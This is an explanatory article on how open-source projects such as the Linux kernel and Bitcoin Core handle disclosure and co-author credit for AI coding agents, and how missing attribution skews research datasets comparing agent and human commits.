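Pinchart still wanted some form of compulsory disclosure, because a rule sets expectations even if some people cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over it, sarcastically suggested that Pinchart give up compilers and text editors too. Torvalds's serious point was that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. That is a good standard for accepting code, but it doesn't address Rostedt's complaint, because reviewers have limited time and would like to know where to look harder.

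By October, Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported removing the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. By early November, the Linux kernel documentation on coding assistants no longer mentioned the tag. An agent still must not add a Signed-off-by line, because only a person can certify the DCO. The human submitter has to review the generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it.

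Some disclosure remains in the kernel's rules. Levin's proposal left a separate document on generated content unchanged, and participants at the Summit suggested describing the use of AI in the cover letter. Reviewers can read that, which is what Rostedt needed. But Git doesn't store cover letters with the individual commits, so somebody who copies only the repository may never find the explanation.

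### Whether a tool can be a co-author

In July 2026, *doc: Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors* (sedited, 2026) proposed a new line for the contributor rules of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network. The project's AI policy makes contributors responsible for understanding their changes. The contributor sedited argued that listing an agent as a co-author undermines this responsibility, because only someone able to understand a commit fully should be its co-author. Seven contributors approved the change, and a maintainer merged it the next day.

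One of the seven, l0rinc, gave the fullest argument. Listing a tool as a co-author, l0rinc argued, spreads responsibility that the author should carry alone, and developers don't list Stack Overflow, a website where they look up answers, either. In l0rinc's view, wanting to credit a tool may even be a sign that the author hasn't understood its output well enough to take full responsibility for it.

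The last point doesn't hold in general, because a developer may understand a change perfectly and still want reviewers to know how it came about. l0rinc ended the same comment with a note that two language models had proofread it, that they weren't co-authors, and that any grammar mistakes were l0rinc's own. A note like that discloses the tools and makes clear who is responsible.

The argument from responsibility is stronger than the test of full understanding, because people disagree about whether models understand code, and more developers will think they do as models improve. It is much easier to say who will answer a maintainer's question in two years or repair the code if it is wrong. Maintainers can't rely on an agent's account to do either, however well the agent wrote the change.

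One contributor to the discussion wasn't sure whether crediting a model might cause legal problems. l0rinc replied by quoting guidance from the US Copyright Office, which says applicants should not list an AI technology as an author merely because they used it. This supports the general idea that using a tool doesn't make it an author, but the guidance is for people registering a copyright and doesn't govern what developers write in a Git trailer.

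A project can reasonably object to "Co-authored-by: Claude" and still want AI use disclosed. But some popular tools write co-author lines, and GitHub already recognizes them, so a project that forbids them without offering another place for the information will probably get less disclosure.

### What happens to research data

Researchers who compare agents with people depend on these credits because they mostly have no other way to tell the two groups apart. Yet in the AIDev collection, 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labeled as human contained explicit agent identifiers, according to an earlier study cited by Horikawa and colleagues.

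That is about 330 pull requests. Some may only mention an agent, for example because they add a settings file for Claude Code. But the search could find only pull requests where somebody had left an identifier, so the true share that agents helped with is probably higher. Counting agents' work as human would usually make the two groups look more alike than they are, which could affect comparisons such as those of message length.

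Asking contributors doesn't always recover the missing labels. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. Its commits had no agent signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. A dataset that labels all unsigned commits as human would include these, and outsiders can't tell whether that label is correct.

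Human work can also be wrongly credited to Claude Code. Taken literally, Horikawa and colleagues' rule for recognizing the tool would also match a co-author trailer for a human colleague named Claude. There can't be many such trailers in their data, but a smaller study of French projects, where the name is more common, might need to check the email addresses.

Trailers can also make a detector look better than it is. In Horikawa and colleagues' sample, 85.2% of Copilot's messages had a co-author line, compared with 6.0% of people's. GitHub's software probably added Copilot's co-author lines and the text "Initial plan". When the researchers left both in, a program that used the words in messages and diffs to recognize Copilot's commits reached an AUC of 0.907, even among commits of similar size. Without them, it reached 0.737.

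Horikawa and colleagues therefore recommend treating the number of signed agent commits as a minimum. They also want agent makers to record attribution when the agent makes the commit. Projects that reject co-author lines could keep this record in another form. If they keep none, more of their agents' commits will enter future datasets as human work.
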